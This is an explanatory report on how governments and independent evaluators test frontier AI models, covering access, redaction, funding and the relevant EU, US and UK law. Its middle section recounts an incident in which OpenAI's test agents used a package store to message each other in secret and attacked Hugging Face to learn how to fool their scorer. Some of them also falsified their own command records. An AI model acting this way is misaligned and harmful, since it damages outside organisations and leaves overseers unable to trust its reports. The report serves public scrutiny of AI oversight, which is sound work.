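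The institute does have some influence. Anthropic says it has used the institute's findings to strengthen its safeguards, and OpenAI can cite an outside government's tests to support its own risk ratings. A company that withholds a model gives up these benefits. McBride thinks this influence will not last, and has called any British strategy that relies on the institute for more than two years "unserious". Cavanaugh and Camilleri are more optimistic about the institute itself. They suggest it should also do work that depends less on early access, such as developing Inspect, its free testing software, and helping British testing companies grow.

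Keeping a dangerous model out of Britain would not be enough to protect the country, because someone who uses the model abroad can attack a British hospital or bank over the internet. UK AISI therefore has reason to test models like Mythos 5.1 even when nobody in Britain can use them. By contrast, if a foreign government stops the export of a medicine, British patients do not take it, and British inspectors have little reason to test it.

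## Who controls the scope of a test and the publication of its results?

A developer that gives outsiders access to test its models can still choose who they are, how long they have access, which questions they may answer and what they may publish. The best-documented example is an investigation of OpenAI in August 2026, because OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the terms they worked under.

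### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an AI agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but agents stuck on impossible tasks found that they could leave messages for one another in a store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

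Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, joined them as a contractor. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and published their report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own account. METR took no payment, which is its standard policy, but the team used about $400,000 of free API credits.

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI said that a model first gained administrator access to the package store on 26 June, and that the agents made their last meaningful attack on Hugging Face on 13 July. The team's analysis supported the second date, but checking the first was outside its remit. These dates suit a study of the attack on Hugging Face but leave out much of what happened at OpenAI. In the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026),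 an agent left the first message on 12 May, and agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters on 19 July.

The agreement listed seven questions the team could ask: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether ExploitGym itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. This was reasonable because OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The question was also convenient for OpenAI, since a fault in the benchmark would be less worrying than a fault in its models.

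The agreement leaves out three questions from a list METR had earlier published for such an investigation: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The team also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, or the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs.

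These exclusions covered some of the facts most embarrassing to OpenAI. In its technical report, OpenAI disclosed that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the package store as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. The team's review covered the dates of that decision, but its questions did not cover the decision itself. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) drew attention to another failure, which was that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings, but METR and Redwood could not check those findings.

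### Six days at OpenAI's offices

OpenAI and the team had planned a single two-day visit. OpenAI then invited the team back twice, and the report changed a great deal each time.

| Visit | Transcripts of agents' work | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same set, about 285 in all | Most of the relevant activity still missing |
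| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Nearly complete for the agreed dates |

To measure how much was missing from the transcripts, the team drew 100 random messages from the board and picked out the 15 that concerned the Hugging Face attack. It searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those messages and found three. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, and offered a fuller set. In that set, the team traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them.

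The team did not learn until the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. The agents had worked out how to appear to run one command while running another, and had shared the method on the message board. At least 96 transcripts contained false outputs of this kind, though the ones the team saw were small tests. A report written after the original two days would probably not have included this.

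OpenAI decided whether to broaden the data it shared, and at first it chose not to. On 3 August the team asked for a broader set but offered to go ahead without it if the report could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying the full request would take substantially more time, and supplied most of the data two weeks later. The team could not search OpenAI's systems itself, so it could only ask for data and test whether what it received was complete.

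It also could not query the model that did most of the hacking, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of the report attributes only about 5% of the activity to the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the internal model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it ruled out some of the most informative experiments, such as changing the agents' instructions to see whether they still attacked.

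Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the team gave most of the reading to AI agents. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The team warned that the agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. When one agent summarised a case in which an attacker had submitted malicious code with a harmless description, it did not make clear that this was deceptive. The team had no specific evidence that the agent had played down the deception on purpose. OpenAI also controlled the speed of this analysis, allowing 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit and ten times as many on the third.

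### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI had the right to redact anything not already public, except a general description of the scope and terms. The team's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version. The team paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases.

One redaction shows that a trade secret can also be evidence for a finding. The agents worked in isolated containers, which sometimes reset and wiped part of the record. The team calculated that resets had erased the record of 7.5% of the agents' activity after the agents found the message board. It thought this figure was too high and gave a final estimate of 3% to 4%, but OpenAI removed the team's reasons, so readers cannot check them. Little depends on this estimate, but a similar redaction could hide the reasoning behind a more important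 number.

OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and the team made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. The team received OpenAI's last edits two days before publication. It did not see OpenAI's own report in advance and so could not respond to it, although OpenAI could write that report knowing what the team had found.

METR needs good relations with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues did not want to discourage those companies from calling in outsiders after the next incident. They say these concerns affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

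Some LessWrong commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to the word "independent". One argued that OpenAI could withhold future access or free credits if it disliked the findings, and wanted legislation to compel investigations after serious incidents. Another agreed that the limits were surprising but pointed out that OpenAI had let the team return twice. OpenAI's public summary describes an "independent investigation", while its technical report also uses "third-party assessment". The second phrase fits the process better because outsiders did the analysis and wrote the conclusions, but OpenAI set the dates, supplied the evidence and made the final decision about what was secret.

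### Why evaluators accept these terms

The evaluators' main argument is that a limited investigation is better than the company's account alone, provided that readers know the limits. The Hugging Face report gives this some support, because it contains many details unflattering to OpenAI's models and its description of the scope shows readers which subjects no outsider had examined. Wijk and colleagues think the report sets an excellent precedent, but it may also encourage other companies to set similar terms, with seven questions and a right to redact, and describe the result as independent.

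METR asks readers of the Hugging Face report to rely on its opening statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. METR also worked with redactions when it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025. Lucas Sato of METR later listed them: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato said that none of these had affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that METR had not intended the report as robust formal oversight.

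A statement like this is useful because an evaluator would damage its reputation by signing a false one. But readers cannot check it, and it covers only what the company cut from the text, not what the evaluator softened or left out to keep the company's goodwill. The Hugging Face team's admission about its judgement calls is valuable for this reason, and few evaluators would have had to make it.

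Disclosing a redaction also lets other people know there is withheld material they can request. In November 2026, a UK parliamentary committee requested METR's unredacted report on Anthropic.

### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays

The developer normally controls the scope of a test and the publication of its results. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access", and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

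Anthropic says a good evaluator should have technical expertise in how evaluations go wrong, hold no equity in the company it evaluates, and not depend on that company financially or operationally. METR does not depend on the companies financially, because it refuses payment. Its operational independence is less clear, since its work requires models, data and computing that only the companies can supply.

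Accenture's position is the reverse. Anthropic pays it for the evaluation, although *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough that it is unlikely to need one client's fees to survive. But the people who run its evaluation business may still want the contract renewed, and Anthropic can choose another evaluator next time. Companies also pay their own financial auditors, but those auditors at least work to accounting and auditing standards, while embedded evaluation of AI has no agreed standards yet.

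Pooled funding would help with the payment problem but would not settle who chooses the evaluator. If companies paid into a common fund but each still picked its own evaluator, an evaluator known for harsh reports could lose work. EU medicines testing avoids both problems because companies' annual fees pay for it and public bodies choose the products and the laboratories.

### The promises of editorial independence

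In September 2026 both companies made public promises about publication. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

In private negotiations, however, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026). According to Stan's summary, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on. The sources are anonymous and may have had an interest in the outcome, but the companies' replies confirm part of their account.

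Anthropic said that the account did not fit all its work with evaluators. Those it has worked with before control their own methods, findings and publications. With new firms, it keeps a right to review and approve reports while they learn how its models work. On this description, METR, which had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, is free to publish, but a newcomer may not be. The approval right is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. A new firm may well misunderstand a complicated system, but Anthropic could correct the firm's mistakes by commenting on a draft or publishing a reply, without a right to approve the report.

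OpenAI denied seeking a right of approval over entire reports. By its account, it normally cuts only confidential details, and evaluators can tell readers when the cuts are large. These are roughly the terms of the Hugging Face investigation.

A company with a right to approve a report can delay or stop it, and readers may never learn that it existed. A right to redact is weaker, because the company can only remove passages and the evaluator can mark the gaps. It can become almost as strong if the company alone decides what counts as secret, because the company can then remove so much that the remaining text is not worth publishing.

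### Trade secrets and rivals

The companies have a serious reason to want some control, because an embedded evaluator sees things that no customer sees and may later work for a rival. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of the information would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It presents as the solution outside evaluators who see the private information and tell the public what they conclude from it.

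This works only if the evaluator can publish enough evidence to support the conclusion. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies regard as crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, how a company trained a model may be its most valuable secret, and may also explain why the model broke into another company's servers.

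According to Reuters, one of two safeguards the parties were discussing is to have the company's employees watch the evaluators work. An observer could stop someone from copying a file, but would also learn which problems the evaluators suspected, and staff might speak less openly in front of a colleague. In the Hugging Face case, the team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and found them forthcoming, so cooperation is possible when the company wants it.

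The other safeguard would prevent evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The rule seems reasonable for individuals, and an evaluation organisation could comply by assigning separate teams. But it would have significant drawbacks if it covered whole organisations. METR staff worked at OpenAI's offices in August, and METR began its embedded work at Anthropic in October. If METR had to pick one company, the others would lose an experienced evaluator, and the public would lose comparisons by people who had inside access to more than one company.

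A company could reduce the need for these measures by combining a few embedded evaluators with many outside testers. Goyal and colleagues describe the two as ends of a range, from a small group with deep access to a large group with limited access but greater independence. Outside testers know fewer of the company's secrets, so it has less reason to control what they publish.

Experts told Reuters that, without agreed standards or legislation, companies could dictate the terms on which outsiders examine them. The Hugging Face case supports this. According to Goyal and colleagues, the breach triggered no mandatory report, so OpenAI faced little legal pressure to accept terms it disliked.

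### Independence from government

A public institute can survive without a company's fees or goodwill, but it answers to a government that may have its own reasons to keep results private. CAISI, for example, can test a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro without the developer's permission, but it cannot be sure of publishing what it finds. The Wall Street Journal revealed that American officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its reviews of models.

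Despite the halt, CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on 23 July. The American government has an obvious interest in publicising the dangers of Chinese models and the gap between them and American ones. The public knows much less about CAISI's tests of unreleased American models. There may be good reasons for this, such as protecting developers' trade secrets or avoiding helping attackers, and one joint report is too little evidence of deliberate bias. But readers who see only the published reports cannot tell whether CAISI's findings about American models were equally unflattering.

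In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI's staff were now answering to the White House, although the centre formally belongs to the Commerce Department. The White House wants to protect American systems from dangerous models, but it also wants American companies to stay ahead, and it negotiates with them over when they may release their models. A bad test result could be useful or awkward for the White House, depending on the company and the timing.

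A government body can still be open about its testing. UK AISI is part of a government department too, and in August it published a detailed account of its own failure to contain the agents it was testing. It also disclosed the setup error in its Zero Energy test. The risk is that this openness depends on the ministers and officials in office.

METR has the opposite weakness, because it needs the companies' permission to examine anything they have not released. It does not report to a government, although UK AISI is among its donors. An evaluator can therefore be independent of the developer, the government, both or neither, so a claim of independence means little unless the evaluator specifies whom it is independent of.

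### Who publishes medicines results

A medicines company can also comment on a test report, but regulators decide whether a failure leads to a recall and how much the public learns.

The Danish Medicines Agency does not name the finished products it checks, so a Danish patient knows less about the test of a particular medicine than a reader of the METR and Redwood report knows about the test of OpenAI's agents.

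Secrecy does less harm with medicines because the regulator can act on results the public never sees. CAISI's voluntary agreements give it no known power to stop the release of a model. If it finds a danger and cannot publish the finding, customers' protection depends on whether the developer or another part of the government decides to act.

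## Which laws let a public tester obtain a model without the developer's agreement?

Of the EU, the United States and Britain, only the EU has laws that let a public body obtain an AI product under a false name or order a developer to open a model for testing. National inspectors can use a false name, and the European Commission has been able to order access since August 2026. The Commission has used its new powers to ask developers questions, but there is no public sign that it has yet demanded access to a model.

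### Sampling under a cover identity

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* governs market surveillance, the checking of products such as toys and machinery once they are on sale. Under Article 14, every member country must give its inspectors the power to demand technical documents, inspect business premises unannounced and acquire samples "under a cover identity". They can also reverse-engineer samples to look for breaches and collect evidence. If a company doesn't correct a fault, inspectors can prohibit the product or order a recall.

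The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends these powers to software. In the text adopted in 2024, Article 74 applies the regulation to AI systems and treats each system as a "product". It also lets inspectors sample systems remotely. An inspector in Lisbon could therefore open a chatbot account under an invented name and test what any customer gets.

An inspector's statutory power to conceal their identity is the closest legal match to taking a box of tablets from a pharmacy shelf. A researcher who gives OpenAI false details, by contrast, breaks a contract. The company may still close an inspector's account if the questions look like an attacker's, because it doesn't know who is sending them. Reverse-engineering a hosted product also achieves little, since the inspector has only its answers.

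The power is also limited to AI systems, meaning finished applications, and doesn't cover the general-purpose models inside them. Inspectors must be looking for a breach of a rule, such as the one requiring chatbots to tell people they are talking to a machine. No rule sets the share of hacking requests that a chatbot must refuse, so an inspector who measured that share would have no legal threshold to compare it with.

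For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, Article 74 also lets authorities see the developer's documentation and training data, and ask for source code if other checks have proved insufficient. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Article 75, also in its 2024 wording, gives it the powers of a market surveillance authority over systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, so it could in principle sample ChatGPT.

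### What the Commission can demand

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission normally begins with Article 91, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024). This article lets the Commission request the documents that the Act requires the provider to keep, and any other information needed to check compliance.

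The power to test comes from the next article. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, which shows the text as amended to 27 July 2026, the AI Office may evaluate a model on either of two grounds:

- to check whether the provider is obeying the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient
- to investigate systemic risks from the most powerful models, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts

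The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member countries. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. The Commission can then request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for refusing.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, added detailed rules. If the purpose of the test justifies it, the European Commission can ask for far more than an API account, including the weights, the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. It can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also set a minimum speed, so a company can't comply with a connection too slow to be useful.

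Under another provision, the Commission can make the developer switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This reduces a risk that testers of hosted models usually have to accept, which is that the developer could learn the questions or train a model on them.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It normally chooses them through an open call or from a standing list, but can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but can't veto one, whereas companies usually pick their own evaluators.

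The rule on contracts may be awkward to apply, because the people with the most experience of testing leading models gained it under agreements with developers. The Commission must take such contracts into account, but it can still appoint someone who has had one. Experts must also keep business secrets confidential, so the public may not see the results even when the experts are more independent of the developer.

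A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). The maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. A company has at least 21 days to reply in writing to preliminary findings, and the Commission normally has five years from the breach to impose a fine.

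If the Commission finds an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said in September that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall could work for a hosted model, but not for weights that people have already downloaded.

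### Whether the powers reach unreleased models

The Act does not clearly establish whether the Commission can evaluate models before release, although *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can. Article 2 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model reaches the market. But a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the Act's threshold for systemic risk, which may happen before release. The power to keep a model off the market would also make little sense if the Commission could act only after release.

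The hardest case is a model that the developer never intends to sell, such as the internal research model that did most of the hacking in the attack on Hugging Face. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the European Commission's powers extend over incidents like this. Nobody will know until the Commission demands access to such a model and a company challenges the demand in court.

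### The first requests

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and on 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed to Euractiv that the requests were the first use of the new powers and that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

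The EU AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into outside organisations. The office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen said the questions covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

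Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal cases that month. Faisal adds that the decision may slip to January. If the Commission finds the replies insufficient, it will have the first of the two grounds for an evaluation under Article 92.

### What the Code of Practice adds

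The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply.

Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test each model that poses a systemic risk, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the developer looks early for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

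After release, signatories to the code must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not train on the evaluators' questions without permission. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 working days.

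On paper, this gives evaluators much of the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed, plus access to a version that customers can't buy. But the developer publishes the selection criteria and chooses among the applicants, so this is still developer-granted access. The code also contains little about embedded evaluators. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November for a workshop in January 2027, the AI Office was still asking experts what these evaluators should be allowed to see and publish, and on what grounds a company might redact their reports.

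### California's SB 53

No federal law backs CAISI's voluntary agreements, and the executive order of June 2026 disclaims any mandatory licensing or clearance, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new leading model. The report must describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing the risks. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

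SB 53 doesn't entitle the state to test anything. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by disclosing that. These disclosures help a public tester mainly by showing where outside testing is missing.

### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American government has strong powers over models, but they come from a law written for another purpose. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. Lawfare reports that the bureau cited a possible jailbreak of the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic couldn't tell in real time which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone until 1 July.

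The bureau used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that an exporter needs a licence for particular dealings. Such letters usually concern specific foreign buyers who may be connected with weapons of mass destruction. Just Security calls this letter's breadth unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner, including those living in the United States.

Lawyers doubt that export law covers foreign access to a hosted model. The model usually stays on American servers, and the foreign customer receives only answers. The Harvard Law Review points out that the answers a customer might obtain don't yet exist, and that the bureau has said potential access is not a "release" of technology. The government could instead have put the model on its list of controlled items, but the entry for model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the bureau rescinded in May 2025.

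#### Does this amount to licensing?

Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), in Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". The Center for American Progress makes the argument at more length, saying that the administration turned its voluntary framework into one companies can't safely refuse by forcing the models off the market. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar view in June, after OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

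The argument is persuasive about the pressure on companies. Commerce required official approval before foreigners could use the two models, which is a licence in the ordinary sense. Any developer that saw a rival lose its best products overnight also has good reason to ask officials for consent before its next launch.

"Licensing" describes the law less well. A licensing system normally has published conditions, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal, and everyone in the same position has to apply. Anthropic instead received a private order after releasing its models. Alan Rozenshtein, also writing in Lawfare, describes a "kill switch" without a coherent legal framework for when to use it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). His description is more accurate, because the government showed that it could stop a release but didn't create a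 procedure for approving one.

The order also gave government testers no right to examine the models. Export controls let officials stop a company from supplying its customers, but they don't require the company to provide a model for testing.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, would create a clearer duty. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee. Larger developers would have more duties under the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

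| Developer | Threshold | Main duties on disclosure and outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows its own safety framework |
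| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years | Give a licensed verifier continuing access |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a very large developer to give its verifier timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary. This access would cover models that only the developer's own staff use. The verifier would be a private organisation with a federal licence, which it could get only by showing independence from the AI industry. The developer could impose only narrow security rules, and the verifier would have to report any important limit on what it saw.

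The bill would also reduce the company's control over the results. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time. The company would publish a version within 30 days and could redact only what it reasonably needed to, for reasons such as trade secrets or national security. It would have to describe and justify the redactions, and a Commerce official could review them. In the Hugging Face investigation, by contrast, OpenAI made the final decision on redactions.

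The developer would still choose and hire its verifier. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce a finding or follow up an incident, but the verifier, not CAISI, would have the right of access. Developers could wait about 18 months after the bill became law before hiring a verifier, because the department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence.

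An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would give the government a larger role. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in 2025. It would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to a Department of Energy programme for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

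The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports, and its summary lists SB 53 among the laws it targets. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one. The company could demand a hearing and go to court. The government could not use any other federal power to restrict a model on those grounds, so it might find it harder to repeat the June order.

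### No British equivalent

The British government does not appear to have introduced a bill that would give UK AISI a statutory right to models. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that legislation would make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding, but none had done so as of early December 2026.

In March 2025 Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced a private member's bill that came closer to compelling access. His Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill proposed a new AI Authority and would have required businesses to let accredited third parties audit their AI systems. It gave no powers to UK AISI, and private members' bills rarely become law without government support.

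### Should access be compulsory?

Supporters of compulsory access can point to the events of 2026. UK AISI did not test at least one important model before its release and had no legal power to demand access. The EU's AI Office found that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered inadequate information about serious incidents. Under a voluntary system, the companies most willing to cooperate also receive the closest scrutiny, while a company with something to hide can avoid embarrassment by declining.

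A clear law could protect developers too. Anthropic lost two products because of a private letter whose legal basis lawyers dispute. A company facing a demand under Article 92 would at least know its purpose, the deadline and the penalty, and could challenge the decision in court. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the June order partly because it was not based on formal testing or agreed thresholds, and a law could require both.

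#### Security

Compulsory access would increase the risk of leaks and of accidents like UK AISI's in July. A government that can demand a model's weights also becomes a target for spies. The EU's power to switch off logging makes these risks harder to manage, because the logs that would show the developer a tester's questions could also reveal a theft.

The EU rules limit these risks by requiring that access suit the purpose of the evaluation and that outside experts maintain security protocols. Most tests can run on the developer's servers, so demands for a full copy of the weights should be rare, though the rules permit them.

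#### Cost and skill

Money is a minor problem for the companies concerned. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a basic audit at $600,000 at most, which is 0.006% of the $10 billion in spending that would make a developer "very large" under the FRONTIER Act. Expert staff are scarcer than money. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people in July, far fewer than UK AISI. The Commission can therefore test only a few models thoroughly, and a company may reasonably expect not to be chosen.

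#### Foreign companies

The EU can fine an American developer because the developer wants to sell in Europe. It has less leverage over a model that the company keeps in the United States or sells only to Americans. A developer could also leave the European market rather than meet a demand, and much of the harm would fall on European customers. Britain, a smaller market, would have even less leverage.

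American law could also forbid what European law requires. If the US government issued another order like the one in June while the Commission was demanding access to the same model, the developer would have to break one law or the other. A British statute would have the same weakness, and it would not have removed the White House's objection to sharing models with UK AISI in September.

#### Cooperation

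Companies sometimes volunteer things that a regulator might not think to demand, such as the prototype safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI shared. A company forced to cooperate may send everything through its lawyers and answer only what it is asked. The EU rules forbid technical obstacles that would seriously impede a test, but no rule can make engineers volunteer their concerns in informal conversation.

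Any estimate of how much a law compelling tests would reduce developers' cooperation would be a guess, because no government is publicly known to have compelled a test of a leading model. Medicines companies cooperate when compelled, but they need a regulator's authorisation to sell their products, and AI developers need no such authorisation in the EU, the United States or Britain.

#### Political misuse

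The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, prefers voluntary testing by CAISI because it believes any "regulatory choke point" will become a political tool for whoever is in office. The June order supports this worry, since the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it issued the order. But the order also shows that a government can exert this kind of pressure without a testing law. The danger comes mainly from the power to block a release, and a legislature could grant the right to test a model without granting that power.

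American courts may insist on a similar distinction between laws that restrict publishing a model and laws that only require access to it. Courts have not settled whether the Constitution protects model weights as speech. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing scheme should include free-speech safeguards in case it does. These would usually mean clear standards, quick decisions and review by a judge. A law that only required a developer to let someone examine a model would restrict publication much less, so it would probably be easier to defend.
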